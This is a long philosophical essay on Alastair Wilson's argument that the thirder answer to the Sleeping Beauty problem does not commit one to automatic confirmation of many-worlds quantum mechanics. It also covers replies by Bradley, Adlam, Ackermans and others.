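# Alastair Wilson on Everettian Confirmation and Sleeping Beauty

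## Why do many-worlds quantum mechanics and Sleeping Beauty look like the same problem?

In *Everettian Confirmation and Sleeping Beauty* (2014), Alastair Wilson argues that a person can answer 1/3 in the Sleeping Beauty problem, a puzzle about probability and memory loss, without having to accept that every observation supports the many-worlds theory of quantum mechanics. His reason is that how often Beauty wakes depends on a chance event, a coin toss, whereas no chance event determines whether the many-worlds theory is true.

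The puzzle became well known among philosophers through Adam Elga's *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (2000). In its usual form, researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday night and toss a fair coin. After Heads they wake her once, on Monday. After Tails they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of that waking with a drug, and wake her again on Tuesday. She knows the whole plan, and the wakings feel exactly alike to her. When she wakes, what should her credence be that the coin landed Heads? (A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1.)

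Halfers, most famously David Lewis, answer 1/2. They argue that Beauty had credence 1/2 in Heads on Sunday and knew she would wake whatever happened, so waking gives her no new information. Thirders answer 1/3. One argument for this is that if the researchers ran the experiment many times, about a third of all wakings would follow Heads, and Beauty cannot tell her present waking from the rest. Elga instead argued for 1/3 from the chance of a coin not yet tossed. The dispute is unresolved. Zhang (2026), in *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds*, defends 1/2 while conceding that 1/3 is the dominant answer. *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) contains a new defence of 1/3, on the ground that being awake is itself information.

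The puzzle is hard partly because of the kind of ignorance Beauty is in. Even if she knew that the coin had landed Tails, and so knew everything relevant about how the world is, she still wouldn't know whether today was Monday or Tuesday. Philosophers use the term *centred evidence* for evidence about who one is, where one is or what time it is. It isn't obvious how such evidence should affect one's beliefs about uncentred questions, such as how a coin landed.

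Quantum mechanics can put an observer in a similar position. When a physicist measures the spin of a particle along some axis, the result is either Up or Down. Before the measurement, the particle may be in a superposition of both, in which each outcome has a number called its amplitude. Sebens and Carroll (2014), in *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, explain that if the theory's basic law, the Schrödinger equation, holds without exception, the superposition spreads from the particle to the measuring device and then to the physicist, so one version of her has seen Up and another has seen Down. Traces of each result spread through the surroundings, a process called decoherence. After that, the two parts of the superposition no longer affect each other in practice, so they can count as separate worlds, or branches.

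In Everettian quantum mechanics (EQM), the many-worlds theory, every possible outcome of a measurement occurs, each on its own branch. In the rival stochastic theory (ST), there is one world and exactly one outcome occurs, by chance. Both theories use the Born rule, which says that the probability of an outcome equals its branch's weight, the squared magnitude of the branch's amplitude. On ST, this is the chance that Up rather than Down will happen, but on EQM both happen, so it is less clear what the probability is a probability of. One reply, which Sebens and Carroll develop, is that an observer who has made a measurement but not yet looked at the result doesn't know which branch she is on, and can have a credence about that.

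### Quantum Wombat and automatic confirmation

Wilson's example of such an observer is Quantum Wombat, who is unsure whether EQM or ST is true. He has just measured a spin, with Up and Down equally weighted, but has not yet looked at the result. If EQM is true, there are now two observers, one about to see Up and the other Down. If ST is true, there is one observer, who will see Up or Down with a chance of 1/2 each.

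He looks and sees Up. Should that make him more confident of EQM? One would think not, since physicists usually take the two theories to agree about what experiments will show. But consider the ordinary Bayesian rule, conditionalization: on learning E, one's new credence in a hypothesis H is one's old credence in H given E. Let E be the proposition that someone sees Up. On EQM its probability is 1, because there is sure to be an Up branch. On ST its probability is 1/2. If Wombat began with credence 1/2 in each theory, his new credence in EQM is

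(1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 2/3.

If he had seen Down, the same calculation would also have given 2/3. Any string of ten results has a 1 in 1024 chance under ST, but under EQM it is certain to occur on some branch. So after ten such measurements the odds are 1024 to 1 in favour of EQM, and he could have worked that out before the first one. This is automatic confirmation, in which any observation supports EQM.

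Even someone whose starting credence in EQM was one in 10^20 would find it the likelier theory after 67 measurements of this kind. Wilson points out that decoherence occurs on timescales of the order of 10^-20 seconds, so branching is constant and only an arbitrarily low starting credence would stay low. Choosing one amounts to ruling the theory out before looking at any evidence, which he finds uncomfortably dogmatic given how seriously physicists take it. The problem also arises for people who don't believe in many worlds, because the calculation assumes only that EQM might be true.

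Darren Bradley's *Confirmation in a Branching World* (2010) illustrates the absurdity with the weather. Suppose a quantum event determines whether it rains. Rain was certain to occur on some branch if EQM is true, but not certain to occur if ST is true, so observing rain favours EQM. The Ancients could then have had overwhelming evidence for many worlds "merely by realizing it was a logical possibility and observing the weather."

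In *On the Everettian epistemic problem*, Hilary Greaves calls the reasoning that leads to this result Naive Conditionalization. She treated the result as a reductio of the rule and replaced it with a special update rule that handles branch weights as ordinary conditionalization handles chances. Huw Price was less sure that Naive Conditionalization was at fault, and he used a Sleeping Beauty case to explain why.

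*Probability in the Everett World*, by Price, describes a version of Sleeping Beauty in which a fair coin assigns Beauty to Group H or Group T. The researchers wake members of Group H on one day out of five, picked at random, and members of Group T on all five days, using a drug to erase their memories between wakings. Beauty wakes and learns that it is Thursday. Everyone in Group T wakes on Thursday, but only a fifth of Group H do, so it seems she should think she is probably in Group T. If the odds were even at the start, her credence comes to 5/6. Price then builds a quantum version in which members of both groups wake only once, but for one group a quantum measurement with five equally weighted outcomes picks the day. The subjects believe the Everett view, on which a subject in that group has five successors, one waking on each day. One subject, Naif, wakes on Thursday and reasons as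 Beauty did. The problem is to explain what he has got wrong.

Price says that anyone who rejects Naive Conditionalization must either reject Beauty's inference too or find a relevant difference between her case and Naif's. He sees no such difference, and provisionally concludes that the rule is "just ordinary conditionalization" and that the fault lies with the Everett view. He then softens this, suggesting that the problem may only be a sign that the view belongs to a class of theories that standard Bayesian methods cannot handle properly, rather than an outright refutation.

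### Technicolour Beauty

Bradley makes the parallel closer with a variant he calls Technicolour Beauty, adapted from Michael Titelbaum. The experiment is the same as the original, except that shortly after each waking the researchers show Beauty a piece of paper that is either red or blue. After Heads, when she wakes only once, a second fair coin decides the colour. After Tails, she sees red on one day and blue on the other, and a fair coin decides the order. Until she sees the paper, Beauty is in the same position as in the original puzzle. In Wilson's own text, the paper is always red on Monday after Tails, which could give Beauty information about the day. Bradley (2014) notes this slip in his reply to Wilson, *Everettian Confirmation and Sleeping Beauty*, and reports that Wilson did not intend it.

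Set beside Wombat's measurement, the case has the same layout.

| Theory | What observers see | Coin | What Beauty sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| ST | Up or Down, on the only branch | Heads | Red or Blue, on the only waking |
| EQM | Up on one branch, Down on the other | Tails | Red on one waking, Blue on the other |

The faulty-looking calculation also applies to Sleeping Beauty. Suppose Beauty sees red paper and takes her evidence to be that she sees red paper on at least one waking. The probability of this is 1 given Tails and 1/2 given Heads, so her credence in Tails rises from 1/2 to 2/3 and her credence in Heads falls to 1/3. Blue paper would have had the same effect. This is an argument for the thirder answer. Bradley attributes something like it to Titelbaum, though he adds that Titelbaum uses a more general formal framework and does not put it in these words. If the reasoning is bad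 in Wombat's case, it seems to be bad in Beauty's too.

### Bradley's urn

Bradley thinks the mistake is to leave out of the evidence how the observer obtained it. He starts from Arthur Eddington's example of a catch in which every fish is longer than six inches. If the net has six-inch holes, the catch doesn't support the hypothesis that every fish in the lake is that long, because smaller fish would have escaped. How strongly a sample supports a hypothesis depends on the selection procedure, which is how one observation comes to be drawn from all those that occur.

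Suppose someone fills an urn according to the toss of a fair coin. If it lands Tails, they put in one big ball and one small one. If it lands Heads, they put in a single ball, and a second fair coin decides whether it is big or small. One ball comes out, and it is small. Does this favour Tails?

Suppose the ball came out through a hole too small for big balls, so that any small ball in the urn was certain to come out. Bradley calls this kind of procedure biased towards smallness. The probability of getting a small ball is then 1 given Tails and 1/2 given Heads, so getting one raises the probability of Tails to 2/3. Now suppose the hole was wide enough for either size, and each ball in the urn had an equal chance of coming out. This is a random procedure. The probability of getting a small ball is now 1/2 given Tails, because the big ball was equally likely to come out, and 1/2 given Heads,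 so the draw is not evidence for either.

The biased procedure can favour Tails, but it does not always do so. If someone shakes the urn over the small hole and nothing comes out, there is no small ball inside, so the coin must have landed Heads.

Bradley applies this to Wombat in two steps. First, he treats the evidence as centred, so that Wombat learns that Up occurs on *this* branch, not just on some branch. Second, he includes the procedure by which Wombat learns this. If only Up branches could support life, the procedure would be biased towards Up, so seeing Up would favour EQM and seeing Down would refute it. For both results to favour EQM, the procedure would have to be biased towards Up and towards Down at once, but an observer confined to one branch sees only one result. Bradley thinks there is no bias in either direction, since Up branches are as hospitable to life as Down branches.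 Wombat's full evidence is therefore "I learned Up by a random procedure", which has probability 1/2 on both EQM and ST and so favours neither.

A parallel argument applies to Beauty. After Tails she is on a red day or a blue day, she can remember only the present one, and nothing favours red over blue. The probability that she sees red is 1/2 whichever way the coin landed, so the paper gives her no reason to raise her credence in Tails.

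Zhang reaches a similar verdict on the coloured paper by arithmetic, without appeal to selection. The probability that a red waking occurs at some point in the experiment is 3/4, and so is the probability that a blue one does. These add up to more than 1 because both occur after Tails. The two possibilities therefore don't exclude each other, so one cannot argue that Beauty should lean towards Tails because she would do so given either one. Her learning that this waking is red, however, does exclude her learning that it is blue.

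On Bradley's treatment, Wombat's evidence can be centred without creating the opposite problem, that no experiment could ever count in favour of EQM. *The Problem of Confirmation in the Everett Interpretation* (2015) sets out an argument for that conclusion from the thesis that someone who learns only where she is in the world should never change her credence about what the world is like. If EQM is true, a measurement result is information of just that kind. But in Bradley's example of the lifeless Down branches, a centred observation does bear on whether EQM is true, because its probability differs between the two theories.

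### The gap and Wilson's repair

Wilson accepts the sampling model and Bradley's conclusion about EQM, but he finds a gap in Bradley's argument. Bradley shows that Wombat's observation cannot be biased towards both outcomes, and then treats it as random. Bradley uses "biased" to mean maximally biased, so that if there is an Up branch, Wombat is sure to see it. But many procedures are neither maximally biased towards both outcomes nor random. For example, a procedure might be biased towards Up alone, or select Up with probability 0.99.

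If the procedure selected Up 99 times in 100, seeing Up would raise the probability of EQM from 1/2 to about 0.66, and seeing Down would lower it to about 0.02. The observation would be far from neutral, but it wouldn't automatically confirm EQM, since seeing Down would count heavily against it. So the gap doesn't undermine Bradley's case against Naive Conditionalization, which Bradley himself says does not need randomness. But the stronger claim that Wombat's observation doesn't change the probability of either theory does need it.

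Bradley's defence of randomness relies on Elga's principle that if two observers in the same possible world are in subjectively indistinguishable situations, one should give equal credence to being either of them. Given Tails, Beauty should therefore consider Monday and Tuesday equally likely, which few people dispute. Wilson calls the principle "a poisoned chalice for Everettians" because it doesn't take branch weight into account. For example, the Up branch might have weight 9/10 and the Down branch 1/10. Before looking, the observers on the two branches cannot tell their situations apart, so the principle gives each branch a credence of 1/2 instead of the Born rule's 9/10 and 1/10.

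Everettians need to address this problem because, as Greaves and Myrvold (2008) stress in *Everett and evidence*, much of the evidence for quantum mechanics consists of observed frequencies that agree closely with calculated probabilities. If EQM came with a credence of 1/2 for each result, then a run of 100 such measurements with 90 Ups, as laboratories would expect, would favour ST over EQM by about 10^16 to 1. EQM would then be close to refuted rather than automatically confirmed. Bradley limits his argument to branches of equal weight, but the principle he relies on also applies to branches of unequal weight. Sebens and Carroll see the same danger, but they respond by arguing that the reasoning behind Elga's principle, properly applied to EQM, leads to the Born rule rather than to counting branches.

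Wilson's more modest repair replaces the indifference principle with an appeal to the symmetry of the set-up. When the weights are equal, the physical situation is exactly the same with respect to Up as with respect to Down. Wombat will see exactly one of them, and no fact could be a reason for its being one rather than the other. Treating either as more likely would be arbitrary, so the procedure is random. When the weights are unequal, the symmetry is gone, so the argument does not apply and does not conflict with the Born rule.

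However, the repaired argument covers only the simplest case, in which the branches have equal weights. For unequal weights, an Everettian still needs an independent defence of the Born rule. Given that defence, the result extends easily. The probability of seeing Up on EQM is the weight of the Up branch, which is also the chance of Up on ST, so seeing Up again favours neither theory.

### Bradley's challenge to thirders

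Wilson grants that the repaired argument works for Beauty too, so that the colour of the paper is no evidence for Tails. Halfers can't use this to refute the thirder answer, because a sensible thirder thinks Beauty's credence in Heads should be 1/3 from the moment she wakes, before she sees any paper. Price had noticed the same thing in his five-day case, where learning that it is Thursday makes no further difference because Beauty's credences have already shifted towards the group with more wakings.

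Bradley uses that earlier shift against thirders. They hold that when Beauty wakes, she has some reason to favour Tails, the hypothesis on which there are more observations. EQM is the hypothesis on which Wombat's measurement leads to more observations. If the cases are alike, Wombat's credence in ST should fall from 1/2 to 1/3 once the measurement is over, and fall again with every later branching. Attending to selection procedures doesn't help, because the shift comes before anyone has looked at a result. Bradley agrees with Peter J. Lewis that Everettians have to be halfers, but his argument also challenges thirders who are sure that EQM is false. A thirder could accept the conclusion and allow that evidence for many worlds is very easy to get. Any thirder who thinks it should be harder to get has to say what about Beauty's situation makes more wakings a reason to believe in Tails, when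 more branches are no reason to believe in EQM.

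## Why does Wilson think the two cases differ?

Wilson answers Bradley's challenge by giving a different reason for 1/3. He concedes that the colour of the paper does not support Tails, so this reason must already apply when Beauty wakes. He takes it from Elga's original article, where it depends on the chance of a coin toss.

### Elga's route to 1/3

The argument rests on three assumptions. One is David Lewis's Principal Principle, the rule that if someone knows the chance of an event and has no inadmissible evidence about it, her credence should equal that chance. Evidence is inadmissible if it justifies a credence different from the known chance, such as a glimpse of the coin after it has landed. Wilson adds that nobody could have such evidence about a future toss without precognition or another form of backwards causation.

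Another assumption is that it doesn't matter when the researchers toss the coin. They will wake Beauty on Monday either way, so they don't need the result until Tuesday morning and could toss the coin on Monday night. The remaining assumption is that, given Tails, Beauty should consider Monday and Tuesday equally likely. This applies the indifference principle that Wilson warns Everettians about, but he finds it unproblematic here.

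Suppose, then, that the toss is on Monday night. When Beauty wakes, there are three possibilities: it is Monday and the coin will land Heads, it is Monday and the coin will land Tails, or it is Tuesday and the coin has landed Tails. If she learned that it was Monday, she would be waiting for the toss of a fair coin, so by the Principal Principle

Cr(Heads | Monday) = 1/2.

The two Monday possibilities therefore have equal credence, and so do the two Tails possibilities, by the indifference assumption. So all three possibilities have equal credence, and since their credences add up to 1, each gets 1/3. Only one of them involves Heads, so Cr(Heads) = 1/3. If the timing of the toss is irrelevant, the answer is the same when the coin is tossed on Sunday.

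One can rule out 1/2 without assuming that the two Tails wakings are equally likely. Beauty never wakes on Tuesday after Heads, so Cr(Heads | Tuesday) = 0. Her overall credence in Heads is the average of the two conditional credences, weighted by how likely she thinks each day is:

Cr(Heads) = 1/2 × Cr(Monday) + 0 × Cr(Tuesday).

This equals 1/2 only if she is certain that it is Monday. If her credence in Tuesday were 1/10, her credence in Heads would be 0.45.

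A halfer has to reject one of the steps. David Lewis rejected the first equation and put Beauty's credence in Heads at 2/3 once she learns that it is Monday. A halfer could instead say that the timing of the toss matters, and answer 1/2 for a Sunday toss but 1/3 for a Monday toss. Wilson objects that Beauty would then bet differently on a coin she knows is fair depending on whether it had already been tossed. He also asks what she should do if the toss comes ten minutes after the Monday waking and her room has no clock. Peter J. Lewis denies the argument's assumption that Beauty's credence in Heads must equal her credence that this is a Heads waking. Wilson replies that Beauty knows the two propositions are either both true or both false.

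### Losing evidence overnight

It is still strange that Beauty's credence changes. She knew on Sunday that she would wake on Monday, and when she does, the researchers haven't yet given her the drug that makes her forget. Elga accepts that she has suffered no mental mishap and has received no new information, by which he means information that rules out a possible world. He explains the change by saying that the time has become relevant to Heads. On Sunday she might have been unsure whether it was 1:01 or 1:02, but her credence in Heads would have been 1/2 either way. When she wakes, she is unsure whether it is Monday or Tuesday, and the answer affects how likely Heads is.

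Wilson describes the change as a loss of evidence, since on Sunday Beauty knew what day it was and now she doesn't. According to *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality*, Monton also argued that Beauty loses her temporal location. Most people lose centred evidence every night without noticing, because by morning they have replaced "today is Sunday" with "today is Monday", but Beauty has nothing to replace it with.

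Wilson introduces the term *effectively chancy* to explain why this should affect her beliefs about a coin. A proposition is effectively chancy for someone now if it is or was a matter of chance and they have no evidence about it that is or might be inadmissible. Chance in David Lewis's sense is the same for everyone, and a coin that has already landed no longer has a 1/2 chance of landing Heads. But effective chanciness varies between people and over time. If a coin has landed and only one of two people has looked, the result is still effectively chancy for the other, who should keep a credence of 1/2.

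On Sunday the toss is effectively chancy for Beauty. But when she wakes, it might be Tuesday, and if it is, her being awake today is evidence that the coin landed Tails. Since she might have inadmissible evidence, the Principal Principle no longer requires a credence of 1/2. Her evidence is inadmissible only if the coin landed Tails, so her credence should move towards Tails. If she learns that it is Monday, she knows that she has no inadmissible evidence. The toss is then effectively chancy for her again, and her credence in Heads returns to 1/2.

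The loss of evidence explains why her credence may move and in which direction, but not how far, since on its own it is as compatible with a credence of 0.45 as with 1/3. The exact figure still comes from Elga's assumptions, particularly the equal split between Monday and Tuesday given Tails. Wilson describes his position as essentially Elga's with a slightly different gloss.

### Why Wombat's credence stays put

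Wombat knows that no coin toss or other chance process decides between EQM and ST. Whichever theory is true was already true before his measurement, with chance 1. Which theory is true was therefore never effectively chancy for him, so it can't stop being effectively chancy when he measures the spin. After the measurement he can still use everything he knew beforehand that bears on the choice between the theories. Beauty can't do the same for the coin, because part of what she knew on Sunday was that the toss was effectively chancy for her.

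Elga's derivation doesn't apply to Wombat either. It needs a conditional credence that a known chance fixes, as the chance of Heads fixes Cr(Heads | Monday). No known chance fixes Wombat's credence in ST given that he is on a particular branch. Starting from credences of 1/2, Wilson's account gives these results:

| Stage | Beauty's credence in Heads | Wombat's credence in ST |
|---|---|---|
| Before sleeping or measuring | 1/2 | 1/2 |
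| After waking or measuring, before looking | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| After seeing the colour or the result | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The last row follows from Bradley's selection argument, which Wilson accepts in both cases. The difference between Beauty and Wombat arises in the middle row, and Wilson attributes it entirely to chance. A thirder who reached 1/3 without appealing to chance would need some other reason to keep Wombat at 1/2.

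One might object that Wombat loses evidence too. Before the measurement, he knows that he is on the one initial branch, about to press the button. Afterwards, if EQM is true, he could be on either of two branches. Peter J. Lewis says, and Bradley agrees, that he "gets lost in the branches". Wilson replies that this loss is irrelevant because it doesn't affect whether anything is effectively chancy for Wombat. This reply appeals to chance again, so it won't persuade anyone who doubts that chance matters. But Wilson has a second reply, which doesn't depend on chance.

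On the overlapping picture of branching, one world splits into two, so the Up branch and the Down branch share a past. On the diverging picture, there were two worlds all along, which match perfectly until the measurement but have no parts in common. In *Everettian quantum mechanics without branching time*, Wilson argues that the quantum formalism allows both readings. If worlds diverge, Wombat was in just one of them before the measurement and did not know whether it was an Up world or a Down world. He was as uncertain about this then as he is afterwards, so he cannot have lost the evidence that the objection says he lost.

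Wilson thinks the choice between these pictures should not affect how strongly past observations support a many-worlds theory. If the analogy with Beauty implies that it does, he thinks the analogy is at fault. Others doubt that there is a real choice. David Wallace (2026), in *The Case for the Everett Multiverse*, suggests that the two pictures may be alternative descriptions of the same reality.

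### The quantum doomsday argument

Yet Wilson (2017), in *The Quantum Doomsday Argument*, presents an argument in which the choice seems to matter enormously. He starts from an older puzzle about the future of humanity. Suppose the total number of humans who will ever live is either twice or ten times the number who have lived so far. Someone who didn't know her place in the order of births would have a 1/2 chance of being among those born by now if the smaller total is correct, but only a 1/10 chance if the larger one is. Learning that she is among them therefore favours the smaller total by 5 to 1. If she began with equal credence in each total, her credence in the smaller one, and so in early doom, rises to 5/6.

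The effect is far larger if worlds overlap. If every branch splits in two once a second, a person has 1,024 versions after ten seconds for each one at the start, so nearly all the stages of her branching life come close to its end. Finding herself at the present moment would then favour her dying now over her dying ten seconds from now by about 1,000 to 1. Branching is really much faster than this, so she should expect to die almost at once. If worlds diverge instead, each life has as many early stages as late ones, and the effect disappears.

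A defender of overlap could try to cancel the doomsday shift with the Self-Indication Assumption, which weights a world's prior probability by the number of observers in it. A longer future contains more observers, so it starts out more probable, and this exactly offsets the shift. But diverging worlds don't share their early inhabitants, so they contain vastly more people than overlapping ones, and the assumption would strongly favour divergence before anyone looked at the evidence. It could also bring back automatic confirmation, because a multiverse contains far more observers than a single world. Overlap therefore seems worse off than divergence whether or not one accepts the assumption.

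Wilson doesn't accept this result. He finds it suspicious that a theory of confirmation should settle a metaphysical question so quickly, and he thinks the error is treating branches as equally likely. If credences follow the Born rule, splitting a branch in two also divides its weight, so the 1,024 later versions have no more weight in total than the one they came from. The doomsday effect then vanishes on both pictures. And if no defence of the Born rule succeeds, EQM is untenable anyway. Wallace's view of branch number also counts against the argument. He holds that there isn't even an approximate fact about how many branches there are, because a description with 100 branches at one scale can become one with 10,000 at a finer scale.

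The later paper therefore agrees with Wilson's earlier claim that the choice between overlap and divergence doesn't matter to confirmation. But it does so only by relying on the Born rule, which his argument about Wombat didn't need when the weights were equal.

Wilson still has to explain why Beauty may treat Monday and Tuesday as equally likely when an Everettian may not do the same with branches of unequal weight. He suggests that each branch is a separate possible world, a view he calls Individualism. Elga's principle applies only to locations within a single possible world, so it covers Beauty's two days but not Wombat's two branches. This would also give Wilson a difference between the cases that has nothing to do with chance. However, it makes a question about credence depend on a metaphysical thesis, and the earlier paper recommended keeping the two subjects apart.

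### Can experiments support EQM at all?

Wilson concludes that EQM is confirmed in the same way as ordinary stochastic theories, and that its opponents would do better to attack its metaphysics. Emily Adlam disagrees in *The Problem of Confirmation in the Everett Interpretation*. She mainly asks whether people in an Everettian universe could have any evidence for EQM's predictions in the first place, rather than whether evidence can favour EQM over a rival that makes the same predictions. Her argument rests on the thesis, mentioned earlier, that learning only where one is should never affect credences about what the world is like.

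Wilson has to reject that thesis because he answers 1/3. On his account, Beauty's credence in Heads rises from 1/3 to 1/2 when she learns that it is Monday, even though she learns only where she is in time. Adlam defends the thesis by arguing that the alternatives go wrong when observers multiply. If a rule gives every copy of an observer the same credence as it would give a single observer, one's credence that someone is repeatedly duplicating one's brain rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1/2 after a thousand copies and 0.999 after a million. She thinks a rule that uses branch weights has the same defect. This looks doubtful, because if a branch's weight divides among its successors, their shares always add up to the credence one already had in the theory.

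Everettians could also avoid the growth in numbers by counting whole histories, which are distinct from the start, as on the diverging picture. Adlam replies with an example from John Leslie, in which a coin toss decides which of two groups of women, one of 95 and one of 5, gets the name "Heads". Learning that Liz is in the Heads group raises the probability that it is the larger group from 50% to 95%. But if we pick out a woman as a member of the Heads group, the probability stays at 50%, because her membership is already part of the description. In the same way, a description of an observer's whole history already includes the result she sees, so if we identify her by that history, her seeing the result cannot be evidence.

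This is a serious problem for anyone who needs to pick out one of the two Wombats before the measurement. But Wilson's case concerns Wombat after the measurement and before he looks at the result. If EQM is true, there are by then two physically separate observers, and each can refer to himself as the one having this thought, without mentioning Up or Down. Adlam herself allows that the location of a thought in the branching structure can determine who is having it.

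Her objection to Individualism is harder to answer. Quantum mechanics is supposed to describe the whole universe, including every branch, so she thinks someone deciding whether to believe it should not ignore most of them. She adds that other branches could in principle interfere with ours, whereas ordinary possible worlds cannot.

Adlam and Barandes (2026), in *Against Many Worlds*, challenge a step that Bradley and Wilson share. If 43 of the 100 marbles in a jar are red, 43% is only a fraction until someone draws a marble. It becomes the probability of drawing red if the draw ignores colour. In EQM every branch occurs and nothing selects one of them, so Adlam and Barandes argue that symmetries between branches are no guide to credence. Wilson's repair of Bradley's argument relies on such a symmetry. If the objection is right, Wombat's case has no selection procedure that could be random.

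However, no random process selects one of Beauty's two days after Tails either. She wakes on both, and hardly anyone concludes that she can have no credence about which day it is. Adlam and Barandes accept that their argument extends well beyond quantum mechanics, to any area of philosophy that uses self-locating probabilities. A thirder who relies on Elga's equal split between the two days therefore has a reason to resist their argument that does not depend on any view about many worlds.

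Wallace replies more generally to critics of this kind that philosophers should revise their assumptions about knowledge to fit successful physics, rather than reject the physics. In a quantum universe, he says, almost all beliefs except those about fundamental physics are probably beliefs about one's own location. This makes Adlam's thesis very hard for an Everettian to accept, but it doesn't show that branch weights can serve as probabilities.

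Wilson's claim that EQM is confirmed like a stochastic theory (ST) depends on branch weights justifying credences as chances do. A run of 90 Ups in 100 measurements supports an ST that gives Up a chance of 9/10. It supports the corresponding version of EQM equally well only if a branch weight of 9/10 justifies a credence of 9/10 in seeing Up. The fact that no chance process decides between EQM and ST gives no reason to think that weights justify credences in this way.

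## Can the presence of chance make the difference Wilson needs?

In his reply to Wilson, Bradley denies that chance can distinguish Beauty from Wombat. He also rejects the derivation of 1/3, in particular the step that sets Beauty's credence in Heads to 1/2 if she learns that it is Monday.

### Two thirds for a coin not yet tossed

Bradley follows David Lewis, who thought the right figure was 2/3. On waking, a halfer of this kind gives Heads a credence of 1/2 and splits the other half equally between the two Tails wakings. If she learns that it is Monday, she rules out the Tuesday waking, and conditionalization gives

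Cr(Heads | Monday) = (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3.

| Possibility | Halfer, on waking | Halfer, told "Monday" | Thirder, on waking | Thirder, told "Monday" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, Monday | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Tails, Monday | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Tails, Tuesday | 1/4 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |

The figures are the same if the toss is still to come. Beauty could be about to toss the coin herself, certain that it is fair, and still think Heads twice as likely as Tails, which Wilson calls crazy. David Lewis had defended this view by saying that "today is Monday" is inadmissible evidence about the toss. Wilson objects that it would be inadmissible only if the puzzle involved precognition or some other backwards causation, which it doesn't.

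Bradley replies that Beauty can have inadmissible evidence without backwards causation. He compares her to someone with an imperfect crystal ball, which shows a picture of Heads if a coin is going to land Heads and nothing if it is going to land Tails. A blank ball is therefore evidence for Tails, and it would be a mistake to decide that the ball isn't working and keep a credence of 1/2. Bradley thinks thirders make the same mistake about Monday. If Beauty learned that it was Tuesday, she would know that the coin had landed Tails, so learning that it isn't Tuesday is evidence for Heads.

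This shows that learning "Monday" should raise Beauty's credence in Heads, but thirders already agree, since on their view it rises from 1/3 to 1/2. It should rise to 2/3 only if it was 1/2 on waking, which is what is in dispute. The ball is also a poor example of evidence without precognition, since a future toss determines what it shows now. Bradley is right that "Monday" can be relevant without precognition, because until Beauty hears it she doesn't know whether the toss is past or future. But once she knows the toss is still to come, it is hard to see what could justify a credence other than the chance.

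Bradley admits that 2/3 is odd, but says that Beauty's situation is odd too, and thinks neither side has a decisive argument. Other halfers, called double halfers, avoid the odd result by keeping the credence at 1/2 even after Beauty hears "Monday", but to do so they give up ordinary conditionalization at a point where she has forgotten nothing.

### Beauty's dreams

Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, argues against David Lewis's kind of halfer by supposing that Beauty has a lucid dream, in which she knows she is dreaming, on both Monday and Tuesday morning, before the researchers might wake her. She has the dream whichever way the coin lands, so she learns nothing about the coin from it, and her credence in Heads should still be 1/2. But she doesn't know which day it is, because on Tuesday she would have no memory of Monday. She should therefore assign part of that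 1/2 to the possibility that it is Tuesday and the coin landed Heads.

Then the researchers wake her, which rules out exactly that possibility. If x is her dreaming credence that it is Monday and the coin lands Heads, her credence on waking is

Cr(Heads) = x / (x + 1/2).

This is below 1/2 whenever x is below 1/2. If she treats the day and the coin as independent and the days as equally likely, x is 1/4 and the answer is 1/3. If x is 0.4, the answer is about 0.44.

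A halfer might object that Beauty can't conditionalize on being awake, because she could never have learned that she wasn't. After Heads, she sleeps through Tuesday. Ackermans answers with a case in which you have no idea which day of June it is, and someone tosses a coin. If it lands Heads and today is not June 1, you will die in five seconds. Five seconds later, you are still alive. You could never have learned that you were dead, but you should clearly be confident of Tails, and conditionalization gives Tails a credence of 30/31.

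One could also object that the original Beauty might not dream. Ackermans replies that the dream contains no evidence about the coin, so Beauty wakes with the same relevant evidence whether or not she dreamed. A halfer who still wants different answers in the two cases has to say that rational credence depends on both Beauty's evidence and the stages by which she reached her beliefs. In the best defence of this view that Ackermans can find, Beauty chooses on Sunday the rule that should make her later credences most accurate, averaging over wakings she can't tell apart. For a dreamless Beauty, the rule gives 1/2. But if she also cares about the accuracy of her beliefs after she hears that it is Monday, the best credence on waking drops to about 0.42 on a standard measure of accuracy.

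The argument depends on the researchers erasing Beauty's memories of Monday whichever way the coin lands. If they erased them only after Tails, she would remember Monday when she dreamed on Tuesday after Heads. So if she had no such memories, she could rule out Tuesday after Heads before she woke, and she would learn nothing from waking. In Bradley's version the researchers erase the memories either way, so the argument applies to him.

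The argument doesn't need a chancy coin. It starts from a credence of 1/2 on Sunday, whatever the reason for that credence, and from the irrelevance of the dream, and it leads to 1/3 without any principle about chance. So if it succeeds, it is a problem for Wilson as well as for Bradley.

### Fermat's theorem and the number of stars

In the second part of his reply, Bradley grants Wilson the derivation of 1/3 and asks what chance contributes to it. Chance explains why Beauty's credence starts at 1/2, but he thinks that whether waking is evidence for Tails shouldn't depend on what that starting credence was based on. He adds that coin tosses aren't really chancy, since the way someone flips and catches a coin determines how it lands. He is willing to pretend otherwise, and takes the ease of doing so as a sign that chance isn't important.

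The remark about real coins isn't a serious problem for Wilson. *Doomsday and Objective Chance* (Thomas 2021) allows a coin to have a chance of 1/2 relative to an ordinary description of the toss, even if a complete microscopic description would settle the result. The distinction between two uses of chance matters more, but Bradley leaves out that in Elga's argument the known chance fixes Beauty's credence in Heads given that it is Monday, as well as her credence on Sunday. To find out whether the argument needs chance to fix that conditional credence, one has to consider a case without chance.

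Wilson had already described a case without chance. On Sunday, Beauty has credence 1/2 that Fermat's Last Theorem, a famous statement about whole numbers, is true. The researchers will wake her on Monday only if it is true, and on both days, with the usual memory loss, if it is false. (A perfectly rational Beauty would know that it is true, but one can still ask how an imperfect one should revise her credence.)

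The argument for 1/3 from long-run frequencies then fails, because a theorem can't be true in some repetitions of the experiment and false in others. The argument from the Principal Principle also fails, because the chance of a mathematical statement is either 0 or 1. Wilson concludes only that there is reason to doubt that the coin and theorem cases have the same answer. He treats the analogy with EQM as indirect support for 1/2, but never says outright that 1/2 is correct.

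Wilson's manuscript also contains a slip. He writes that if Beauty's credence in the theorem is 1/2 on waking, it becomes 1/3 when she learns that it is Monday. But she wakes only once if the theorem is true, so her credence in it should rise to 2/3, as a halfer's credence in Heads does, and 1/3 should be her credence that it is false.

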